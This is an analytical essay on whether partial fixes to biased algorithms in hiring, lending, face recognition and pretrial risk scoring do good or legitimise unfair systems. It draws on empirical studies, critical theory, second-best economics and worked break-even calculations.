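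Whether human decisions are worse than an algorithm's is an empirical question, and researchers have rarely compared the two directly. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, compared them at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The developers wanted accurate predictions and did not correct for bias in past hiring decisions.

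About 40,000 people applied, and the algorithm estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin toss guaranteed about half of the 800 an interview and left the others to the usual human screeners. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

The screeners chose about half of the candidates left to them. The guarantee raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, so the extra interviews went to people whom the algorithm had approved and the screeners would have rejected. Of these people, 37% passed. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. Those hired were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by the crude measure of how many lines of code they added or deleted.

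Cowgill says that the algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. This is the most important result for fairness, but it has the least support. In the unfinished March 2020 draft, the section on differences between groups is blank, some comparisons read "X%" instead of giving a number, and the increase in accepted offers is 18% in one place and about 15% in another. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm found able candidates whom people had overlooked, but much weaker evidence that it was fairer, and it covers only one job in one location.

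Cowgill also explains how an algorithm can learn from biased decisions and end up less biased than the people who made them, but only if those people are inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter who prefers famous colleges repeatedly chooses between two applicants. The applicant from a little-known college would pass an interview 80% of the time, and the one from a famous college would pass 40% of the time.

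If the recruiter still picks the applicant from the little-known college 40 times in 100, the records will contain 32 offers to those applicants and 24 to the others. An algorithm that follows the records will learn to prefer applicants from the little-known college, who are the better ones. If the recruiter picks them only 25 times, the records will contain 20 offers to them and 30 to the others. The algorithm will then choose the applicant from the famous college every time and do worse than the recruiter. Cowgill suggests that bias about race or gender may be too consistent for algorithms to overcome in this way, even where bias about grades is not.

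Other evidence favours algorithms in some settings. In a field experiment on recruitment by Avery and co-authors, showing evaluators an AI score closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women. They found that the AI tool would need to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than the process without AI. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of pretrial decisions in New York, in which an algorithm could in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most. That figure is a projection from past cases, and judges might not follow the algorithm's advice.

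People can also follow that advice too readily. Among applicants who had not withdrawn, Cowgill's human screeners agreed with the algorithm's choice 60% of the time when they didn't know what it was, and 85% when they did. If a company leaves the final decision to a person, that decision may therefore be much closer to the algorithm's than to the one the person would have made alone.

So the third premise is often true, but it leaves out some alternatives. A court could release more defendants without scoring them, and a lender could make a larger fix. Whether these options are realistic depends partly on the people in charge. If a manager rules out a fuller repair because it would delay a launch, the unrepaired system is the alternative only because of that decision. The partial fix is still better than doing nothing, but a company that could easily have done more deserves criticism.

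### Why the maker's motive may not matter

The fourth premise is hard to deny when applied to a single fix. In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm's developers were only trying to predict job offers, but they may have helped overlooked candidates.

Insincerity might even do some good, through what the political theorist Jon Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who professes a principle for show may have to act on it later, because dropping it as soon as it becomes inconvenient would expose the pretence. For example, a bank might boast that it treats women fairly only to please a regulator, but its employees, customers and critics can then hold it to that claim.

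Elster developed these ideas by studying how politicians write constitutions. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, he observes that groups tend to defend their own interests in impartial terms. Large parties gain from majority voting, but they argue that the country needs it for stable government. Small parties gain from proportional representation, and they defend it by appealing to democracy and broad representation.

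Elster also points out that such appeals work only because some people are sincere. If nobody cared about the public interest, nobody would gain by invoking it. Similarly, a cynical manager has a reason to keep a promise about fairness only if someone who cares can tell whether it has been kept. Companies make many decisions about fairness in private meetings, where hypocrisy constrains people less than it does in public debate.

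People can break even public, written commitments. Elster gives an example, though it involves a political bargain rather than a profession of principle. The Czech parliament included a Senate in the 1992 constitution, which many people saw as an offer of seats to Czech members of the federal parliament if they voted to dissolve Czechoslovakia. Once the federation had ended, the Czech deputies broke the promise, and three years later they had still not scheduled Senate elections.

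Hypocrisy is therefore a reason not to dismiss a fix just because its maker is insincere, but a weaker reason to expect the maker to do more.

### When a fix keeps a system in use

A larger weakness is that the argument compares the repaired system with its alternatives at one moment and assumes that the fix does not affect how long or how widely people use the system.

Suppose the lender's original model wrongly rejects 150 qualified applicants in the first group every year, the repaired model rejects 120, and human loan officers would reject 90. Without the fix, complaints would force the lender to abandon the model after two years and return to loan officers. Over ten years, 1,020 qualified applicants would be wrongly rejected, 300 by the model and 720 by the officers. If the fix quiets the complaints and the lender keeps the repaired model for all ten years, the total is 1,200. The fix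 prevents 60 wrongful rejections in the first two years, but that gain is cancelled by the end of the fourth year, and over the decade the fix leads to 180 more wrongful rejections.

A fix can do the same kind of damage by leading more organizations to use a system. If three other lenders of the same size replace similar loan officers with the repaired model, their qualified applicants lose 90 loans a year, while the first lender's qualified applicants gain 30. A similar worry arises when a company improves its face recognition software because of an audit and more police forces then buy it.

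In these cases the third premise is false, because the fix has changed the alternative to the repaired model. From the third year on, that alternative is the loan officers, who are fairer, rather than the unrepaired model.

Longer use can also be an advantage. If the loan officers would wrongly reject 200 people a year, every extra year with the repaired model spares 80 of them. But long use may make a system harder to improve. Cowgill notes that algorithms remove the inconsistency in human decisions that let the first algorithm learn about overlooked candidates. Later versions may have less to learn from unless the company deliberately experiments.

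Defenders of partial fixes can repair their argument by adding the premise that the fix does not keep the system in use at the expense of something better. This is probably true of a small change to a threshold that nobody outside the company hears about. It is less certain when a company advertises its fix, because the announcement may persuade critics to stop complaining. But the civilising force of hypocrisy depends on that publicity, since the announcement also commits the company to fairness.

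## The case that partial fixes legitimise unfair systems

Some critics think that partial fixes regularly keep unfair systems in use by making them seem acceptable, so that they meet less opposition than their effects would justify. The critics call this legitimation. They can accept that the lender's fix gives loans to 30 more qualified people, but they object that it also makes the lender's system harder to oppose, and that people may lose more from this in the long run than they gain from the loans.

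A partial fix could legitimise an unfair system in four ways, which writers who make this case often fail to distinguish. It can narrow the debate from whether the system should exist to how accurate it is. It can remove a practical obstacle to using the system more widely. It can satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for more. It can also give the system's owner a defence in court or in public. Each can happen without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

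### Narrowing the debate to accuracy

In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that the focus on bias in AI is a diversion. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works, summarises their three objections. People who treat bias as a problem of computation lose sight of its social causes. Correcting bias can backfire, because a face recognition system that works better on women of colour makes them easier to watch. And the debate distracts from larger questions, such as why private firms collect the gains from automated systems while society bears the costs.

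Weinberg also describes an example from Overdorf and colleagues. Uber could adjust the algorithm that matches drivers with riders so that drivers of every race and sex were equally likely to find work and earned similar wages. The algorithm would then pass a fairness test, even if it held down every driver's pay to increase Uber's profit.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the point through satire. Its imaginary company grinds old people into food. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, picks out those who look older than 60, and sends drones to collect them. The narrators, who are earnest researchers, audit the system and find that it selects 44.6% of cisgender white men but only 11.2% of cisgender black women. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rate for these women rises to 51.1%, while the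 rate for the men stays the same. Across all groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates falls from 44 percentage points to 16. The researchers also give each victim ten seconds to appeal.

Defenders of partial fixes can easily answer this version. The fix makes no group safer, so it is levelling down, which they already reject. But suppose the fix had lowered every group's rate to 0.7%, the lowest in the first audit. That would be progress, because it would save many lives, and it would leave no gap between groups. The company would still be killing people for being old and friendless. The satire is therefore a good argument against discussing only error rates, but not against reducing them. It also applies best to systems with an objectionable purpose, and lending money is not usually objectionable.

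In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues in more measured terms that work on algorithmic fairness is narrow because it has copied three habits from American antidiscrimination law. The first is looking for a culprit, with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" taking the place of a prejudiced person. The second is considering one trait at a time, and who loses but not who gains. The third is counting only rights, opportunities and resources, which misses harms to dignity such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls".

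Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can hide unequal harm. If a lender wrongly rejects rich and poor applicants at the same rate, the rich will still have more time and money to contest the decision. Closing the last four points of the gap in the loan example would not change that. Despite these limits, Hoffmann accepts that fairer distribution of opportunities and resources can be part of a solution.

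### Making a system usable on more people

Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, objected to efforts to make face recognition software work better on black people's faces. The software often failed to detect those faces because developers had trained it on unrepresentative data, and groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League were campaigning against such biases. Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, asked who would benefit if the software could reliably identify black people. Half of American adults were already in a law enforcement face recognition database, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death.

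Hassein thought that the software's failures gave black people some temporary protection, and that campaigners could cite its unreliability when demanding that police stop using it. A fix would take away both advantages even if it changed nobody's opinion of the police, since forces that had avoided the software only because it worked badly could start using it.

Collecting the data for a fix can also do harm. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes an effort to collect face scans from black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for $5 gift cards. The institute connects this to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that bring in marginalised people and do them more harm than good.

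Some funders of fairness research openly hope that it will lead to wider use of AI. Weinberg's own survey received money from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon. The call for proposals mentioned encouraging people to accept and adopt AI by making it trustworthy. Weinberg objects that the call took the benefits of AI for granted.

Hassein's argument is strongest when the software fails to find a face. Software that matches a black person's face to somebody else's photograph doesn't hide that person from surveillance, and it could send the police to the wrong person. Fixing that error would protect innocent people, even if it also persuaded more police forces to buy the product. Wider use can also do good. The health algorithm underestimated how sick black patients were, so if more hospitals adopted a repaired version, more of those patients would get the care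 they needed.

### Satisfying people who would have pressed for more

Weinberg's survey describes researchers who presented a calmer public as a benefit of their fix. In 2016 Goel and colleagues studied New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They found that the policy was racially discriminatory and that many stops lacked reasonable suspicion. They proposed simple rules to guide officers towards stops likely to turn up a weapon. They wrote that this "could temper public reaction to the policy, including resentment and distrust of police". Weinberg worries that such a change would make policing look ethical while leaving the criminalisation of poverty untouched.

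The public can become calmer because a policy does less harm. If the police stopped far fewer innocent people, there would be less to resent, and public anger ought to fade. The fix legitimises the policy only if opposition falls by more than the harm does, so a critic who claims this needs evidence about both.

The legal scholar Alan Freeman made this argument about the US Supreme Court's rulings on race in 1978, in *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law*. He argued that the Court had mostly taken the perpetrator's perspective, in which discrimination consists of wrongful acts by particular people and ends when they stop. From the victim's perspective, discrimination consists of living conditions such as a lack of jobs, money and housing, and it ends when those conditions end. Black children had won the right to attend schools that officials had not deliberately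 segregated, but not the right to an integrated school or to one with as much money as white children's schools.

According to Freeman, this approach makes people complacent. Under it, anyone who has not committed a wrongful act can feel innocent, has no duty to improve the conditions that remain, and resents being asked to help. Hoffmann sees the same attitude in companies that send their staff to all-day seminars on unconscious bias and then "count our demons exorcized".

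In *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment*, Crenshaw (1988) adds that reform can deprive a movement of its target. "White Only" signs were degrading, but they affected all black Americans and gave them something obvious to organise against. After the signs came down, some black people could take up new opportunities while others could not, and it became harder to unite them. A large gap in a lender's error rates could serve as a target in the same way. Campaigners can easily explain why a ten-point gap is wrong, but may struggle to interest a newspaper in a four-point one.

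### Giving the owner a defence

Freeman's account of the law also explains how a fix might protect a company in court. A victim of discrimination had to identify someone at fault and prove that this person's conduct caused the harm. The law treated disadvantages with no identifiable culprit as accidental or deserved. A lender that has measured and reduced a gap can more easily argue that nobody is to blame for the rest.

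Companies have used ideas of fairness as a defence before. Weinberg cites Ochigame's research on American insurers, who priced policies by risk group. When civil rights and feminist activists objected, the insurers promoted "actuarial fairness" and presented it as a technical matter. The public argument moved from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies made similar claims of statistical objectivity to stop a proposed ban on their scores.

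These cases show that a company can use a definition of fairness to avoid regulation. They are weaker evidence about partial fixes, because the insurers seem to have defended their practices without changing them. Northpointe similarly defended COMPAS against ProPublica's criticism by pointing out that its scores meant roughly the same for black and white defendants. A company that already meets one criterion of fairness may not need a fix to defend itself.

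*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier satire with two of the same authors, concentrates on this motive. Its target is pluralistic alignment, which means training language models to reflect the values of different communities. The company's founders recall first adopting the language of fairness to silence critics. When the critics began to call for regulation, the founders offered to build values into the AI instead. The new product scores well if it kills members of each group at the rate the community prefers. A satisfied customer remarks, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." Hong and colleagues explain in a note that they do not consider all alignment work evil, but they think treating values as a technical problem is not enough if the technology still enables harm.

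### Algorithmic reformism and reparation

In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) uses the term "algorithmic reformism" for efforts to make an algorithm fairer, more accountable or more transparent without changing the problem it addresses. Balch thinks these efforts have largely failed because big technology companies control the money, hardware and talent, and reforms depend on their goodwill. For example, transparency would help the public, but companies profit from keeping their best models secret. Secrecy also lets them blame a "rogue algorithm" when something goes wrong.

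Balch illustrates the alternatives with an imaginary food bank. Its algorithm reaches the most people by giving everyone as little as possible, except the last person in line, who gets whatever is left. A reformist team would make the portions fair, explain them, and let people dispute them. A more ambitious team would involve the food bank's users and ask whether some other way of distributing food would reduce undernutrition more. The most radical team would ask why some groups lack food in the first place, and might look at how donors choose which food banks to support.

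The example supports partial fixes better than Balch may have intended. People at the food bank eat better after the reformist change, and nothing in the story suggests that the change makes anyone less likely to ask why they were hungry. Balch calls such reforms important but insufficient on their own. This is a much weaker claim than saying they legitimise injustice, and defenders of partial fixes can agree with it.

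Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, argue that attempts at algorithmic fairness perpetually fail. They want to replace fairness as the goal with "algorithmic reparation", which would use algorithms to redress past and present injustice. They set out an earlier version with Michael Yang in 2021, using the example of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked applicants down for any sign that they were women. In their account, quoted in Johnson's (2023) *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, reparation would have meant making gender one of the main variables in the model instead of trying to hide it. Amazon would have raised the scores of women and of transgender and non-binary applicants, possibly lowered scores that reflected stereotypical signs of white masculinity, and corrected for combinations of gender with race, age and disability.

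Suppose the tool gives a man 70 points and a woman 60. Four points of the difference are a penalty for signs that she is a woman, and the other six reflect experience she lacks because firms rarely hired women for such jobs. An ordinary fix would remove the penalty and raise her score to 64. Reparation would also add points for the missing experience, and someone at Amazon would have to decide how many.

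American law might treat the two steps differently. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that removing a feature that causes bias is often just a way to avoid discriminating, whereas affirmative action must meet strict requirements. If courts drew the same line for gender, Amazon could probably restore the four points but might struggle to justify the rest.

Reparation of this kind still only changes a score. Amazon would go on ranking applicants by algorithm and could advertise the new version as fairer, so the change could legitimise the tool as an ordinary fix could. Johnson accepts that the new weights would not go far enough, and calls for an overhaul of how power and opportunity work in the technology sector.

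### Why ambivalence strengthens the worry

None of the four mechanisms requires a cynical team. The researchers in the first satire are sincere, and a careful audit by committed people may reassure the public more than a careless one. Ambivalence matters because it affects when a team stops working on fairness. An engineer who wants applicants to be treated equally will see the remaining four-point gap as unfinished work, while one who just wants the issue closed can stop at any number a manager or regulator will accept.

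Such numbers are easy to find. After the lender's fix, qualified applicants in the first group are 20% more likely to be turned away than those in the second (24% against 20%). They are also 95% as likely to get a loan (76% against 80%), and a team that wants to move on will report the 95%. The team can also choose which fairness criterion to report. Separation and sufficiency usually conflict, and a model often comes close to satisfying one of them without any repair.

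Fairness checklists could make stopping early even easier. Weinberg describes workshops in which Madaio and colleagues designed such checklists with 48 practitioners. Some participants feared that people would cut corners or fill in the lists superficially.

In one respect, ambivalence makes a partial fix less likely to legitimise an unfair system. A team that cares little about fairness may not bother to publicise a small fix, and a fix that nobody hears about cannot placate critics. The fix could still make the product work for more people, and the company's lawyers could still cite it years later.

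### Replies from defenders of partial fixes

Whether fixes have these effects is an empirical question, but the critics rely mainly on history, reasoning and satire. Freeman interpreted court rulings, Hassein reasoned about who would use better software, and both satires use invented results. A fix could even increase opposition, because a company that announces it has narrowed a gap admits that the gap existed.

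Refusing a fix also harms people. In the ten-year loan example, the lender wrongly rejects 1,200 qualified applicants with the fix and 1,020 without it, because complaints lead the lender to replace the unrepaired model with fairer human loan officers after two years. But complaints often fail, and if the lender kept the unrepaired model for all ten years, it would wrongly reject 1,500.

The assumption most favourable to the critics is that the fix would guarantee the model's survival. Even then, refusing the fix would reduce wrongful rejections, on average, only if the complaints had more than a 62.5% chance of success. The chance would have to be higher still if complaints might also succeed against the repaired model. Critics who want a system to stay visibly unfair therefore need good reason to expect that the complaints will succeed, and the applicants who lose loans in the meantime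 have not agreed to take that risk.

Crenshaw agreed with Freeman and other critics of civil rights law that legal reform had helped make continuing inequality look fair, but argued that they had ignored how few options black Americans had. Demands for legal rights worked because they appealed to principles the country already professed. President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, because a dispute over school desegregation had become a crisis of federal power. Crenshaw doubted that he would have sent them just because protesters wanted black children to have an equal education. Crenshaw concluded that for black Americans, "winning and losing have been part of the same experience."

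Crenshaw's defence of reform applies better to fixes that outsiders win through an audit or a campaign than to fixes that an ambivalent company chooses for itself. Civil rights laws were concessions to an organised movement that could keep pressing for more, whereas a lender's engineers may adjust a threshold without any applicant knowing.

Another reply is that practitioners who hear that only transformation counts may do nothing, because an engineer can change a threshold but cannot redistribute wealth. Someone who already doubts that fairness is part of their job may happily agree that the real problem lies in society and go back to other work. Hong and colleagues mock this excuse through narrators who acknowledge concerns that their data practices exploit people, then say that a remedy is outside the scope of their paper because it would require institutional reform. Like the critics'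 claims, this reply is a prediction that needs evidence. It also does little to answer Hoffmann and Balch, who ask for more than technical fixes but do not ask anyone to stop making them.

### Which mechanisms survive the replies

The replies most weaken the claim that fixes satisfy critics, because that claim depends entirely on how people react. Some critics may lose interest after a partial success, while others may conclude that pressure works and ask for more. Without evidence about which reaction is more common, the possibility that critics will lose interest is a poor reason to deny loans to 30 people.

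The claim that fixes narrow the debate is still useful as a warning, because people who discuss only error rates will never ask whether a court should use risk scores at all. But people can improve a system while arguing about whether to keep it, so the warning is a reason to discuss the system's purpose alongside the fix rather than to refuse the fix.

Hassein's point about wider use is strongest where poor performance limits a harmful practice, as it may with police face recognition. A fix can then do harm even if every critic keeps protesting. The point is much weaker for a loan model that already scores every applicant, unless the fix leads other lenders to adopt the model.

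The worry that partial fixes give owners a defence also still applies, because a company that can convince a judge or a regulator does not have to win over the public. How well the defence works depends on what those officials accept. A regulator who is content with "95% as likely to get a loan" will let the lender make no further changes. One who asks how many qualified people the lender still turns away, and what it would cost to approve them, could use the same records to demand a larger fix.

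## The case for judging each fix by what it leads to

The same fix can do good in one setting and harm in another, so some writers argue that people should judge each partial fix by what it leads to, rather than treat all of them as progress or as a trap. These writers count the 30 applicants who get loans, but also what happens later to those applicants and to everyone else the system affects. They compare the fix with other possible reforms as well as with the unrepaired system.

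Some computer scientists hold a version of this view. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats an algorithm as a policy choice and recommends designing it for its consequences. A college's admissions policy, for example, has to balance competing priorities, and mathematical definitions of fairness are poor tools for doing that.

### Formal and substantive fairness

Green distinguishes formal from substantive algorithmic fairness. Formal fairness concerns whether the algorithm treats people properly at the moment of a single decision. Separation and sufficiency are formal criteria. Substantive fairness concerns whether using the algorithm reduces inequality between social groups, so it also covers what happened before the decision and what follows from it. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores is formally fair, even if its black applicants had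 far fewer educational opportunities.

Green proposes two strategies for doing better. One is to reduce the disparities that feed into a decision, for instance by funding schools more equally. The other is to reduce the harm to people the decision goes against, for instance by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Both strategies ease the conflict between separation and sufficiency. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 defendants, the tool wrongly flags 170 people in the first group and 130 in the second because more people in the first group reoffend. If better schools and housing lowered the first group's reoffending to the second group's level, the same tool would wrongly flag 130 people in each group and satisfy both criteria. If the numbers stayed the same but a flag led to help with housing instead of jail, the tool would still wrongly flag more people in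 the first group, but those mistakes would do much less harm.

Green thinks formal methods, which check an algorithm's statistics, are appropriate when a decision neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse.

### Risk scores and pretrial detention

Green applies these ideas to the American practice of jailing some defendants before trial. Many courts demand cash bail, so defendants who cannot pay wait in jail. Reformers, including US senators, have proposed using risk scores instead to decide whom to detain.

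The first step is to work out what the inequality consists of. Black defendants reoffend at a higher rate than white defendants, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination. Detention adds to their disadvantage because it makes a conviction more likely and reduces later employment. Even a perfectly accurate score would send a larger share of black defendants to jail. It would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, so a team looking for gaps in error rates would find no gaps to fix.

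The second step is to look for reforms that address these causes and harms. Education, welfare and affordable housing can all reduce crime. Several places have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending has not increased there. Some programmes offer high-risk defendants social and material support.

Green waits until then to ask whether an algorithm could help. Several states already use algorithms to clear criminal records faster, and courts could use risk predictions to decide who gets support.

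The case against risk scores depends partly on how little they have achieved. Green reports that they have not increased releases as much as people expected, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways. If the scores had freed many thousands of people, there would be a strong case for using them while campaigning for further reform. Because the immediate benefit has been small, even a moderate risk of entrenching detention could outweigh it.

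### Reforms that make later reforms easier

Green accepts that every available reform is incremental in some way, and does not want reformers to hold out for a perfect society. To choose among reforms, *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) uses a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz. A reformist reform improves an existing system on that system's own terms, while a non-reformist reform starts from what people need and makes a limited change in that direction, usually one that makes larger changes easier later.

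A risk score is a reformist reform, because its premise is that courts should keep jailing people before trial and need a better way to choose them. Ending cash bail and pretrial detention is a non-reformist reform for people who eventually want to abolish prisons. Green argues that this is politically possible, citing 2018 polls in which 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Nationally, 46% of voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had long promoted risk scores, announced that the scores could no longer be part of its solution.

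Green compares the usual approach in data science to a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the best next step. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain behind it.

Gorz's distinction is about how reformers arrive at a change, and Green notes that the two kinds of reform can look alike from outside. An engineer who adjusts a lender's threshold because a regulator complained is not pursuing a non-reformist reform in Gorz's sense. But if the lender also publishes its error rates, campaigners can use them to demand more. Anyone who judges fixes by what they lead to should care more about that effect than about what the engineer intended.

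### Why closing one gap may not help

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, reach a similar position through political philosophy. They observe that fairness researchers usually imagine a fair world in which some statistic is equal across groups, then treat any gap as an injustice to reduce. But similar gaps can have very different causes. At American universities, the gap in representation between Asian and white students violates the same fairness criterion as the gap between white and black students. A university needs to know more than the statistic to decide which gap to close, because discrimination helps explain why black students are behind but not why Asian students, who have also faced discrimination, are ahead.

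A team can also close a gap in a way that hurts some of the people it means to help. Lipton and two colleagues had earlier studied this problem with real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They used a method that could not consider gender directly but had to accept men and women at equal rates. It favoured applicants who resembled the typical woman in the data, such as those interested in human-computer interaction. This helped women in that field but hurt women who wanted to study machine learning, where men were the large majority. Closing the measured gap this way would have made the programme less welcoming to women in the fields that had the fewest of them.

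Fazelpour and Lipton complain that researchers normally evaluate a fix on one model at one moment. A fix can also change how people behave. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2020) simulates a job market in which only some employers adopt fairness measures. Applicants then have a reason to choose employers strategically, which changes who applies to each firm.

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about partial improvements, called the theory of the second best. If the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable, even if it is still possible.

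*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three goods that are equally important to consumers. Ideally, none of them would be taxed. But if the government cannot remove a 10% tax on the first good, people will buy too little of it and too much of the other two. A small tax on the second good partly corrects this, and the best rate is about 4.6%. If the second good is already taxed at a rate of up to 9.6%, removing that tax makes people worse off, although it brings the economy closer to having no taxes. If the tax on the first good is 100%, removing a tax of up to 61% on the second also makes people worse off.

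Fairness works similarly. In an ideal world, colleges would ignore race, but an algorithm that ignores it cannot correct for biased recommendation letters. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, likewise argues that even if race would not matter in a perfectly just society, ignoring it now would not necessarily make admissions more just.

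The theorem shows only that a step towards the ideal may do harm. That is a good reason to distrust a team whose only evidence is that a gap has narrowed, but it does not cast doubt on a benefit the team can observe directly, such as loans to 30 qualified people.

### Local improvements and distant ideals

Even a fix that clearly helps may lead away from a better arrangement. The philosopher Gerald Gaus called this dilemma "The Choice". In an example from Gaus (2018), officials decide which public goods to provide, and markets determine everything else, including incomes and jobs. This society scores 50 out of 100 for justice. The ideal society, where citizens would vote on public goods, incomes and jobs, scores 100.

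If citizens start voting on public goods while markets still set incomes, their society will look more like the ideal. But the rich may dominate the votes, and justice could fall to 40. If officials set incomes instead, justice might rise to 60, but society would be further from democratic control. Similarly, a better risk score could do more good this year than a small step towards ending pretrial detention, but it could also commit the court more deeply to detention.

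Gaus was much more sceptical about ideals than Green is. He doubted that anyone can know how a very different society would work, and expected our view of the ideal to change as we approached it. People who give up a definite improvement for a distant goal may therefore be pursuing the wrong goal.

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used simulations to estimate the drawbacks of each approach. They created grids of 1,089 squares, each representing a possible society with an assigned value, and had simulated agents move one square at a time. "Problem-solvers" moved to the best neighbouring square and stopped when none was better than their own. "Idealists" moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to the ideal.

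Only 35% of problem-solvers reached the ideal. On average, problem-solvers stopped at a society worth 73% of the ideal, so those who fell short averaged a little under 60%. All the idealists reached it, but 17% of their steps made things worse. When the researchers made some squares impossible to enter, the share who reached the ideal fell to 31% of problem-solvers and 67% of idealists. In that version, 6% of idealists and no problem-solvers got stuck somewhere worse than where they had started.

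These percentages describe invented landscapes, and Hankins and colleagues made things easy for the idealists by telling them where the ideal was. A court couldn't use these simulations to choose a reform, but the results make it hard to believe that either steady improvement or loyalty to an ideal is always the better strategy.

### Two break-even calculations

A fix that reduces the harm from each decision can leave total harm unchanged if it leads people to use the system more. If a fix reduces harm per decision by 40%, total harm returns to its original level when the system makes about 67% more decisions, because 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1. In general, if a fix reduces harm per decision by a fraction r, the growth in use that cancels it is r / (1 − r).

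| Reduction in harm per decision | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |

Modest growth can therefore cancel the benefit of a small fix. But this calculation assumes that the new decisions replace something harmless. Suppose the original model wrongly rejects 10 people in every 100, the repaired model wrongly rejects 6, and the human decision-makers it replaces elsewhere wrongly reject 4. Each new set of 100 decisions then adds only 2 wrongful rejections, so use would have to grow by 200% to cancel the benefit. If the human decision-makers wrongly reject 6 or more, no amount of growth would cancel it.

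The effect of a fix also depends on whether it delays the system's replacement. Suppose a system does 100 units of harm a year and its owner would replace it after five years with something harmless. A fix that lowers the harm to 80 units a year prevents 100 units of harm over the five years. If the fix also delays the replacement, each extra year adds 80 units, so the fix does more harm than good if the delay is longer than 100/80 of a year, or 15 months.

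This result also depends on how harmful the replacement is and when it would arrive. If the replacement would do 30 units of harm a year, each year of delay adds only 50 units of harm, and the break-even point is two years. If the owner was going to replace the system after one year, the fix prevents only 20 units of harm, and a three-month delay cancels that benefit. A partial fix is therefore riskiest when a much better system is about to arrive.

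By the same arithmetic, a smaller fix can be better. Suppose a team reduces harm only to 95 units a year but publishes its error rates, and campaigners use them to get the system replaced after four years instead of five. Total harm is then 380 units, compared with 400 under the larger fix, which doesn't change the replacement date.

### Questions to ask before making a fix

A team can start by asking who gains. It should be able to describe the people who will get a different decision and estimate their number. At the lender, they are 30 qualified applicants and perhaps some borrowers who will default. If nobody gains, the fix is levelling down. The team should also look within each group, since an average can hide people who lose out, such as the women who wanted to study machine learning.

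The team should then find out whether the fix will expand the system's use. Engineers may not know, but their sales colleagues can tell them whether customers have been refusing the product because of the flaw. If so, the team needs to know what those customers do now without it. This is a much bigger concern for a company selling face recognition to the police than for a lender adjusting its own threshold.

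The team should also ask whether the fix makes the next step easier. Recording results by group does, because someone can later measure the remaining gap, which is harder to do if the team has deleted data on sex. A court that signs a long contract for a better risk score may find it harder to stop using scores, while a court that first limits scores to serious charges already depends on them less.

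Finally, can outsiders check the result? They need the error rates for each group and the number of people affected, not just a ratio that makes the fix look good. Outside checks also make the team's other answers more reliable, because someone can compare the team's predictions with what happened.

A fix can be worthwhile without a good answer to every question. A small, unpublicised change to a loan threshold helps identifiable people and probably won't expand the model's use, but outsiders cannot check it. The lack of outside checks is a reason to publish the figures, but it doesn't justify leaving the 30 applicants without loans.

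### Whether anyone can forecast these effects

An obvious objection is that nobody can predict most of what a fix will lead to. Green recommends running experiments on how people respond to a system's advice before the system goes into use. These could show that judges misuse a risk score, but not whether legislators will lose interest in bail reform five years later. *Social Reform in a Complex World* argues that society is too complex for a general strategy of either solving immediate problems, which can undermine long-term justice, or pursuing an ideal, which we cannot identify confidently enough.

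One response is to adopt a default rule. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who don't know how one market affects another should follow the rule that would be right in an ideal economy. The equivalent for fairness would be to close a gap when in doubt. Lipsey replies that under Ng's own assumptions it is better to leave things as they are, and that under more realistic assumptions no policy is best in general.

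Ignorance alone therefore doesn't show that either side is right, but a team usually knows something. It may know that 30 people will get loans and have no particular reason to expect later harm, which is a good reason to go ahead. It also doesn't need a precise forecast. In the example with a 15-month break-even point, if the fix has only a one-in-four chance of delaying the replacement, the delay would have to last five years to cancel the benefit on average.

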